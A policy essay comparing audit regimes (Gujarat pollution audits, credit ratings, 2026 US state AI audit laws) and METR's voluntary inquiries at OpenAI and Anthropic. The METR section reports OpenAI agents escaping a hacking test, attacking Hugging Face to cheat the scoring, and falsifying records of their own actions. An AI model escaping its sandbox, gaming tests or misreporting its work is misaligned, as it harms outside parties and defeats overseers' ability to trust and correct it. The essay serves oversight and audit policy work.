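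The calculation assumes that auditors know when they are being dishonest, which isn't always true. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports on research by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who blame both financial incentives and an unconscious bias towards findings that help the client. They examined 95 carbon offset projects that earlier research had found to overstate their climate benefits. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025), 64% of the auditors still active and approved by Verra, the largest offset registry, had been involved in these projects. Because the researchers deliberately chose bad projects, this figure doesn't measure how often auditors fail, but it does suggest that the problem extends well beyond a few rogue firms. Giles called it structural in Mongabay's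 *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Penalties may do little about a bias that auditors don't notice, but assigning auditors at random removes some of its cause.

### From the experiment to the law

Gujarat adopted much of the new system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. According to 3ie, which funded the study, academic auditors re-check the work. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions the accuracy bonus when describing the statewide scheme, and both give results only from the experiment, so it is less certain how well the permanent version works.

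3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local politics. The courts were already monitoring pollution, citizens were campaigning about it, and even industry and the auditors agreed that the old system did not work. AI developers who are happy with the evaluators they choose would have less reason to accept a similar reform.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors. But the rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can choose their auditors under that clause, the old conflict of interest could return. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could also damage the auditors' credibility.

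### What Gujarat cannot show about AI

The experiment shows that better incentives can make auditors more honest when the truth is easy to measure. In Gujarat, a college could check an auditor's reading by taking a second sample at the same place with the same equipment. Evaluations of AI models are harder to check, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either lying, and the developer may have changed the model between their tests. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could then reward evaluators for using the same conventional methods as the re-checkers, even when an unusual test might have found a serious fault.

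Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and those organisations would need time to learn each developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues accept that in complex fields, such as financial auditing, assigning auditors for several years at a time may be better.

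Above all, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant. In the year before the experiment, it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the study plants that later submitted audits. Even so, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system. AI audit laws, such as those in California, Illinois and Virginia, could use random assignment, central payment and re-checks, but the experiment is no reason to expect developers to behave better if nobody acts on the reports.

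Some of these difficulties could also help AI auditing. In a market with only a few auditors, each has a valuable reputation to protect, which may give it a reason to stay honest even when its clients pay it. Credit ratings are a severe test of this argument.

### How American rules made ratings compulsory

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond and gives its opinion as a grade, such as AAA for the safest. John Moody published the first public ratings in 1909, in a manual about railway bonds. Investors bought the manual because they found it useful, and they were free to ignore it.

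*An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) explains how the relationship changed in 1936. To keep banks solvent, federal regulators barred them from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. This saved the regulators from judging each bond themselves, but it gave private opinions the force of law. Other investors now had to watch the ratings too, if only to know what banks were allowed to buy.

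Insurance and pension regulators later adopted the same shortcut. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created an official category of rating agency and admitted Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. It published no criteria for joining and admitted only four more firms in the next 25 years. Mergers then reduced the total to the original three. By 2004, according to Kruck, at least eight federal statutes, some 50 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations referred to ratings.

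Around 1970 the agencies also stopped charging investors and began charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated. White thinks one reason may be that photocopiers made the manuals too easy to share. Regulation probably contributed too, because borrowers needed a rating before banks could buy their bonds and so were willing to pay for one.

### What happened in 2008

For about three decades this conflict of interest did little visible harm. White finds no noticeable sign that the agencies gave in to pressure when they rated companies, cities or governments. They made mistakes, such as rating the energy company Enron a safe investment until five days before its bankruptcy in 2001. But investors could eventually see such mistakes, and they would stop trusting an agency that made too many.

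Mortgage securities, by contrast, combined hundreds or thousands of home loans into bonds so complex that most investors could not judge them without a rating. Issuers shopped around for the agency that would give the best grade. When house prices fell, the grades collapsed. By June 2009 S&P had downgraded 90% of the most complex securities, called collateralised debt obligations, that it had rated AAA when they were issued between 2005 and 2007, and 80% had fallen below investment grade. Of the simpler mortgage bonds issued with a AAA rating in the same years, 52% had fallen below investment grade.

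Dishonesty was only part of the cause. Almost everyone in the housing market believed that prices would keep rising, so the agencies would probably have been too optimistic whoever paid them. White also describes a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which issuers shopping around for ratings create a bias even if every agency is honest. If three honest agencies estimate the risk of default at 2%, 5% and 8%, the average is 5%, but an issuer who can choose will publish the 2% estimate. A developer that could consult several AI evaluators and publish only the most favourable report would produce the same bias.

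Reputation therefore protected investors reasonably well while they could check the results and no single deal mattered too much, but it failed when the products were opaque and the short-term profits were large. Advanced AI resembles the mortgage securities more than ordinary bonds, because few outsiders can tell whether an evaluation was any good.

### Why the agencies kept their power

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which ordered federal agencies to remove their references to credit ratings within a year and find substitutes. By the end of 2016, Kruck reports, they had effectively carried out only a minority of the act's requirements on rating agencies. Every alternative had a serious drawback:

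- If regulators ignored differences in risk, banks would have a reason to buy the riskiest bonds that the rules allowed.
- Market prices could amplify booms and crashes.
- Banks could rate their own investments, but they would be tempted to flatter themselves, and small banks lacked the skill.
- A government rating agency would be expensive, and investors might not trust it to rate bonds without political interference.

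Regulators had relied on the agencies for so long that they had never built the expertise to replace them. Investors had also come to rely on the agencies, and many kept using ratings because everyone else did. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. The EU learned from the American experience and decided in 2013 not to rush its own withdrawal.

Regulators instead tightened their supervision of the agencies, which may have strengthened the agencies further. White (2009) had predicted in Senate testimony that heavier regulation would protect the established firms from competitors. Kruck adds that official supervision signals to investors that the agencies are indispensable and now safe to trust. In 2006, Congress had already required the SEC to publish criteria for new entrants. By 2013 there were ten approved agencies, but the seven smaller ones accounted for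 only about 3.5% of outstanding ratings.

### Dependence is a separate problem

Central payment might have made the ratings more honest, but it would not have made the agencies replaceable. Kruck argues that a regulator finds it harder to take power back from an intermediary that was strong at the start, was given a lot of authority, and has held it for a long time. An AI regulator can do little about the first condition, since the evaluators worth using already have rare skills. It can do more about the other two, for instance by not writing one organisation's tests into dozens of rules, and by setting a date when its reliance on any evaluator ends unless renewed.

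Gujarat's re-checks caught auditors who lied, and they also gave the regulator an alternative to those auditors, because engineering colleges were paid to practise the same work. An AI regulator could use its own staff or a university in the same way, and could then dismiss a poor evaluator without losing its only source of knowledge.

A system of random assignment still needs an official list of auditors, and the SEC's list protected three rating companies. The SEC opened it only after market participants had relied on those three for 30 years. The regulator should therefore publish its entry criteria from the beginning and help new evaluators gain experience on less demanding work.

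## State laws on independent AI auditors in California, Illinois and Virginia

Three American states passed laws on independent AI auditors in 2026. Illinois will make the largest developers hire one every year. California will set criteria for auditors and keep a register of them, but developers there will not have to use one. Virginia ordered a study. Several of these schemes are based on the idea of a regulatory market, which would give private firms much more power than auditors usually have.

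### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from two weaknesses in the usual ways of regulating AI. Legislatures and regulators have a technical deficit because they lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into precise legal requirements. Industry standards bodies have that knowledge but also a democratic deficit, because they decide how much risk to people's health is acceptable in return for efficiency without being elected. Critics of the European AI standards make much the same complaint about democratic legitimacy.

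Hadfield and Clark would leave the political decisions to government and the technical work to private firms:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate, and each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
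3. The government requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. The government supervises the regulators and keeps them competing.

A private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems performed. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build such tools, but they expect competition to lead private regulators to invest in them. A successful private regulator could also get licences in several countries and adapt its service to each.

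Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations and Clark worked at Anthropic, so both had links to companies that such a market would regulate. Even so, their proposal is stricter than most existing law because companies could not opt out.

### Would private regulators compete by being lenient?

Companies could look for the most lenient private regulator, as issuers of mortgage bonds did with rating agencies, and private regulators could attract clients by requiring less of them.

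The licence is meant to prevent this. The government tests each regulator's methods against the required outcome, so a regulator that attracts clients by tolerating harm should fail. The government would also make rules to protect the integrity of the market.

This is a good answer where harm is frequent and easy to count, as with bank fraud, but a much weaker one for catastrophes. If a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients at 1%, and a lenient one lets it rise to 2%, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years and the lenient one has a 90% chance. The government could not tell them apart by results, so it would have to judge their methods, which takes the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work everywhere, and frontier models may be one of the hardest cases.

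### California's verification organisations

California's SB 813 initially resembled a regulatory market. Its official source was Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Under an early draft, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short.

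Developers would have had a strong reason to seek a certificate, because it would have protected them in court. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how this protection shrank:

- **Affirmative defence.** In a lawsuit over an injury or property damage, a developer could have defended itself by proving that the model had a certificate at the time.
- **Rebuttable presumption.** The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise.
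- **The enacted law.** An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The protection therefore did not survive in any strong form. A jury may hear that a developer passed an audit and still find the developer negligent. Legislators were right to remove the defence, since a developer could have picked a lenient certifier and left an injured third party to bear the cost. But removing it also took away developers' main reason to volunteer for audits.

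They also dropped a proposed state commission. According to a California Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice.

The enacted law gives the work to an existing state agency, the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 it must publish criteria for verification organisations, set application requirements, and develop procedures for suspending or removing those that perform badly. The deadline applies to these rules, so the first organisation could be designated later.

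The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, employs enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law covers AI systems and models in general, so an organisation could assess recruitment software as well as a frontier model. Clients may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings on each client.

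Developers do not have to hire a verification organisation, so California is mostly orchestrating, by convening and endorsing. It will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it will endorse verification organisations by recognising those with proven expertise. Recognition could help them find customers, although the agency must also state publicly that it is not endorsing any AI system or model.

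### California's register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter with auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the same agency. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows California's frontier AI law would probably count, but a test of how well a model can hack would probably count only if it formed part of such an audit.

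To register, an auditor must supply its business details, any accreditations, the standards it uses and a service description of up to 500 words. It must also explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test whether the auditor is competent, and the register must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement. Customers could easily mistake a registration number for a mark of quality, especially since auditors must display it in their advertisements.

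The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or negotiate for a job with the client while they take part in the audit.
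- It may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited matter as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends, so auditors who hope to work for the client may be more lenient.

AB 1405 requires auditors to state the limits of the audit in their report, including any gaps in the evidence or access they were given. This is one of the law's best provisions, because readers can tell whether the auditor found no problem or was unable to look for one. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

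The agency may investigate reports of misconduct. It can remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but the board may know little about AI.

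### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and says its law goes further than both by requiring independent audits. The House passed the bill 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

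The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. A company that first meets the definition after that has 90 days before its duty starts.

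The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, protects its unreleased models from theft and manages the models it uses internally.

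The auditor checks whether the company has met these requirements and followed its own framework, but does not have to test the model. Like the EU code, the Act lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company could pass its audit by following a weak framework.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions help prevent theft, but they make an audit harder to re-check because the auditor may have kept little of the evidence. By contrast, AB 1405 requires California auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years.

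The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and name the people who took part. The lead auditor must sign the results.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each one as far as those concerns allow.

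The company also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the Act again provides for a redacted version. Officials therefore have no clear right under the audit rules to check whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some.

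Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a company of that size €15 million. A company can incur the Illinois penalty by skipping the audit or by breaking its own framework. An honest auditor may therefore give the attorney general evidence against a paying client, which gives developers good reason to look for a lenient auditor.

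### Virginia's study

Virginia also began with a licensing plan. As introduced in January 2026, HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency, which runs the state's computer systems (VPAP, 2026). A new advisory board would have helped the agency license and audit these organisations.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to reject what it called a "broad, mandatory" verification regime. The bill's official summary describes licences for verifiers but does not mention requiring developers to hire one, so "mandatory" seems exaggerated.

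Virginia's enacted law only orders a study. The state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), the commission must consider the risks, whether measures for them are available, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. It must consider licensing only if it first recommends a framework. There is no public sign of its report yet.

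Fathom (2026) celebrates Virginia as the first state to advance Fathom's model through legislation, and reports votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. Those majorities are weak evidence of support for licensing because the votes were for a study, which is easy for legislators to approve.

*Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reported in October that a state watchdog had found shortcomings in AI oversight at the agency the original bill would have put in charge. The watchdog criticised unclear rules and a lack of guidance on assessing risk. An agency with these gaps is badly placed to judge whether an outside firm assesses risk well. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, nevertheless said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026).

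### Who picks, pays, accredits and checks

| | Regulatory markets | California | Illinois | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer use one? | Yes | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Undecided |
| Who picks? | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The developer | Undecided |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer | Undecided |
| Who accredits? | The government, by licence | The Government Operations Agency designates verification organisations and registers auditors | Nobody | Possibly a state agency |
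| Who checks the work? | The government, against required outcomes | The agency, mainly after complaints; the accountancy board for accountants | Nobody routinely | Undecided |

California and Illinois both forbid developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. This prevents one obvious form of bribery, but a developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under a system that combined random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Neither California nor Illinois has adopted any of these measures.

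Illinois could fairly easily arrange for auditors to be paid centrally, because the Act already charges large developers for their share of the cost of administering it. Legislators could raise that charge to cover the audits and let a public body choose the auditors. They could also pay a university to repeat part of each audit, provided the university had the same access as the auditor.

### Does Illinois require a profession that does not exist?

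Early in the Illinois debate, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments the following week clarified who could conduct audits. Curran then became one of the bill's sponsors.

The Act now excludes people with no relevant expertise, but its requirements are still easy to meet. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that once hired such an expert as a consultant might argue that it qualifies. The Act also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are well established for company accounts but not for AI safety. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published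 by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on all three states' legislation, names only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. It is a voluntary framework that NIST published in 2023.

Illinois will not need many auditors at first. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers, and the Illinois definition is narrower. A handful of competent firms could probably do all the work. The harder problem is that few firms have every skill the work needs. Accounting firms know how to examine records and internal controls, while organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know how frontier models behave. The sensible solution is for them to work together, although an evaluator that helped a developer write its framework should not then audit it. AB 1405 forbids such self-review. The Illinois Act bars a developer and its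 auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not expressly ban self-review and relies on the auditor to disclose other conflicts.

In such a small market, each audit firm would depend heavily on one or two clients, and a developer unhappy with its auditor would have few others to choose from.

TechNet, another technology industry group, objected that Illinois would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is only partly fair, because an auditor can check objectively whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether a senior employee approved the release. But if the company's framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has to guess what that means. A useful assessment needs a precise question and criteria that the developer cannot change afterwards. It also needs enough access to answer the question, and someone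 with the power to act on the answer. Illinois provides the access and, to a limited extent, the power, but leaves most of the criteria to the company.

California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, and California's register is due a year later. Developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors without an official list. Illinois could later accept Californian designation as evidence of competence, which would give verification organisations customers that California's voluntary scheme does not guarantee.

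Illinois was still right not to wait for the AI auditing profession to develop. Few firms will train staff for a service that nobody has to buy, and the 18 months between signature and the first audits give them a reasonable amount of time to prepare. The early audit reports will probably offer modest assurance, and legislators should be careful not to give developers legal protection in return for obtaining them.

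### Should auditors pay when a model causes harm?

Making auditors liable for bad reports gives them a financial reason to be careful. Under strict liability, the most severe form, an auditor that approved a developer would have to pay for later harm even if it had done its work well. Supporters can argue that courts should look only at the result because outsiders struggle to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

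Holding auditors strictly liable is impractical for frontier AI. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million from a client whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage despite a careful audit. Strict liability for the full amount would cost the auditor an expected $10 million, five times its fee. It would have to charge far more or refuse the work, which would worsen any shortage of auditors. If the catastrophe did happen, a small firm would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims. The developer has more money and much more control over the model, so it is the better party to hold responsible for the harm itself.

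A negligence rule would suit auditors better because they would pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. A legislature could also cap their liability at a multiple of the fee, which would keep it a serious deterrent without driving careful firms away.

Neither California nor Illinois has created a special liability rule for auditors. An auditor in California can lose its registration, while the penalties in Illinois apply to developers. The Illinois Act preserves existing legal remedies, so an injured person could try to sue an auditor under ordinary law. They would probably struggle to show that the auditor owed a duty to a stranger.

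Auditors also have some incentive to be careful, to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But few firms are able to audit a frontier developer, and they may be as hard to replace as the credit rating agencies were after 2008.

To apply a negligence rule, courts also need an accepted idea of what a careful audit involves, and they would have little to compare the first AI audits with. California's criteria may therefore help even outside the state. If the criteria describe in detail the evidence and expertise an audit needs, a judge could use them to recognise an auditor that fell far short.

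## METR's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic

Illinois will not require its first AI audits until 2028, but in 2026 the largest developers voluntarily let in a private evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. That summer and autumn, it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models and estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

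### An evaluator that developers do not pay

METR began as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in late 2023. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR takes no money from AI companies either, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. An offended developer therefore cannot threaten METR's income the way a factory in Gujarat could threaten an auditor's, but it can refuse METR's next request for access.

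### Six days at OpenAI

The first inquiry concerned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face.

METR and OpenAI agreed on an independent investigation on 29 July, and METR published the results four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days and had about 285 records of what individual agents had done and "thought". After METR pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more records, bringing the totals to six days and about 1,300 records. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

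METR's main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible by mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.
- The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.
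- In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using the roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but admits it might not have noticed.

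The credits are a smaller problem than they look, because METR could have paid the $400,000 itself with less than 1% of its recent funding commitments. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold and switched off filters that had blocked the analysis. METR needed both changes and could not have bought them, so it depended much more on OpenAI's permission than on its money.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed in public the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. It also excluded the agents' use of such message boards since May and their compromise of more OpenAI systems after 13 July,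 both of which OpenAI had already reported publicly.

METR had asked for more in its public proposal. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the team could not run the main model, which the company said it had deactivated, and did not investigate the training. The report describes in detail what the agents did but therefore explains much less about why OpenAI had produced agents that would do it, and preventing a repeat requires knowing both.

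### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second inquiry was longer and addressed a broader question. If AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, each generation may help build the next one faster, and safety work may not keep up. METR wanted to know how far this had already gone at Anthropic.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists data on training methods and computing power, unreleased models' scores, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

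METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation that readers can follow uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's best score on this index was rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

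The result depends considerably on how the analyst calculates it. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this very uncertain too.

So the public calculation is good evidence that progress has sped up but rather weak evidence of how much. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

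This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same, and the inquiry was about the danger of moving too fast. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which motive explains which redaction. Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but no expert outside the inquiry can check.

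METR's access was still worth having, as a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report shows. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned that Anthropic was less sure in private only because an outsider had read both versions.

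### What the companies could remove

| | OpenAI inquiry, August 2026 | Anthropic inquiry, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | METR and OpenAI agreed on it; OpenAI invited the team back twice | Anthropic offered the access |
| What the company could remove | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| What it did remove | Some technical details, and all but 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
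| What METR told readers | That nothing important was missing except where the report noted it | That important evidence was missing, with a table of what it could and could not discuss |

Neither company could use its right to redact to veto METR's conclusions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. If METR had not been able to disclose this, readers of the November report would naturally have assumed that the benchmark index was METR's main evidence.

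Disclosure of this kind does not reveal pressure on the wording. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR corrected mistakes and also changed the report's emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had not needed further invitations.

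### How much assurance the inquiries gave

The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

1. At the first level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides.
2. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly.
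3. The third requires much stronger checks on whether the company is deceiving the auditor.
4. At the fourth, the auditor checks continuously and could rule out significant deception.

The OpenAI inquiry belongs at the first level. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and it had to accept the company's word that nobody had edited the records. To check whether the records were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board OpenAI had handed over, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. This check was sensible, but it covered only that board.

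The Anthropic inquiry came closer to the second level because METR had eleven weeks and a wide range of confidential data. But it examined one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole, so it meets only part of that level's description.

These levels measure how confident METR could be. Readers of the November report have less assurance, because they must trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Neither inquiry was strictly an audit, because METR was not comparing the company's conduct with fixed criteria. The companion review was closer to an audit, since it tested a published statement against the company's own data and threshold.

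### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary access has so far survived criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR far more data. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, a step towards the resident evaluators that Dario Amodei wants the law to require. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks testing its internal monitoring of AI agents, and METR published a report on the weaknesses they found.

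There is also a good argument that compulsory audits would be premature. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. If she is right, a law that fixed the contents of an audit now could commit auditors to poor tests. OpenAI's invitations to return show the advantage of a flexible arrangement, because the investigators learned what data they needed only once they were on site.

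Cotra's argument also counts against how the Anthropic inquiry ended. She wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can challenge it and better standards can develop. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR published a major conclusion without most of the best evidence. METR can learn how to investigate from inquiries like that, but everyone else learns much less from them.

The stronger objection is that a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes. METR's earlier pilot study of risks from internal AI agents, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and let participants leave silently. A company with something serious to hide could do so, or never join. The record of voluntary inquiries therefore comes from companies that did not expect the findings to seriously harm them, and it is poor evidence of how a developer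 that did expect such harm would behave.

Voluntary access suits research such as the Anthropic assessment, where the method is new and nobody accuses the company of harming anyone. It is much less suitable for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because another company was the victim and OpenAI still decided which dates the investigators could examine. A law could require an outside inquiry after a serious incident, let a public body set its scope, and let the investigators choose their methods. Developers would then have less power to punish METR for a harsh report by not inviting it back.

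### The part public bodies played

No public body ran either inquiry, though several supported METR or followed up its work. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the EU AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. This public money makes METR less dependent on developers but creates other conflicts of interest. For example, the UK institute, a listed funder, chose METR as an outside reviewer of its testing accident.

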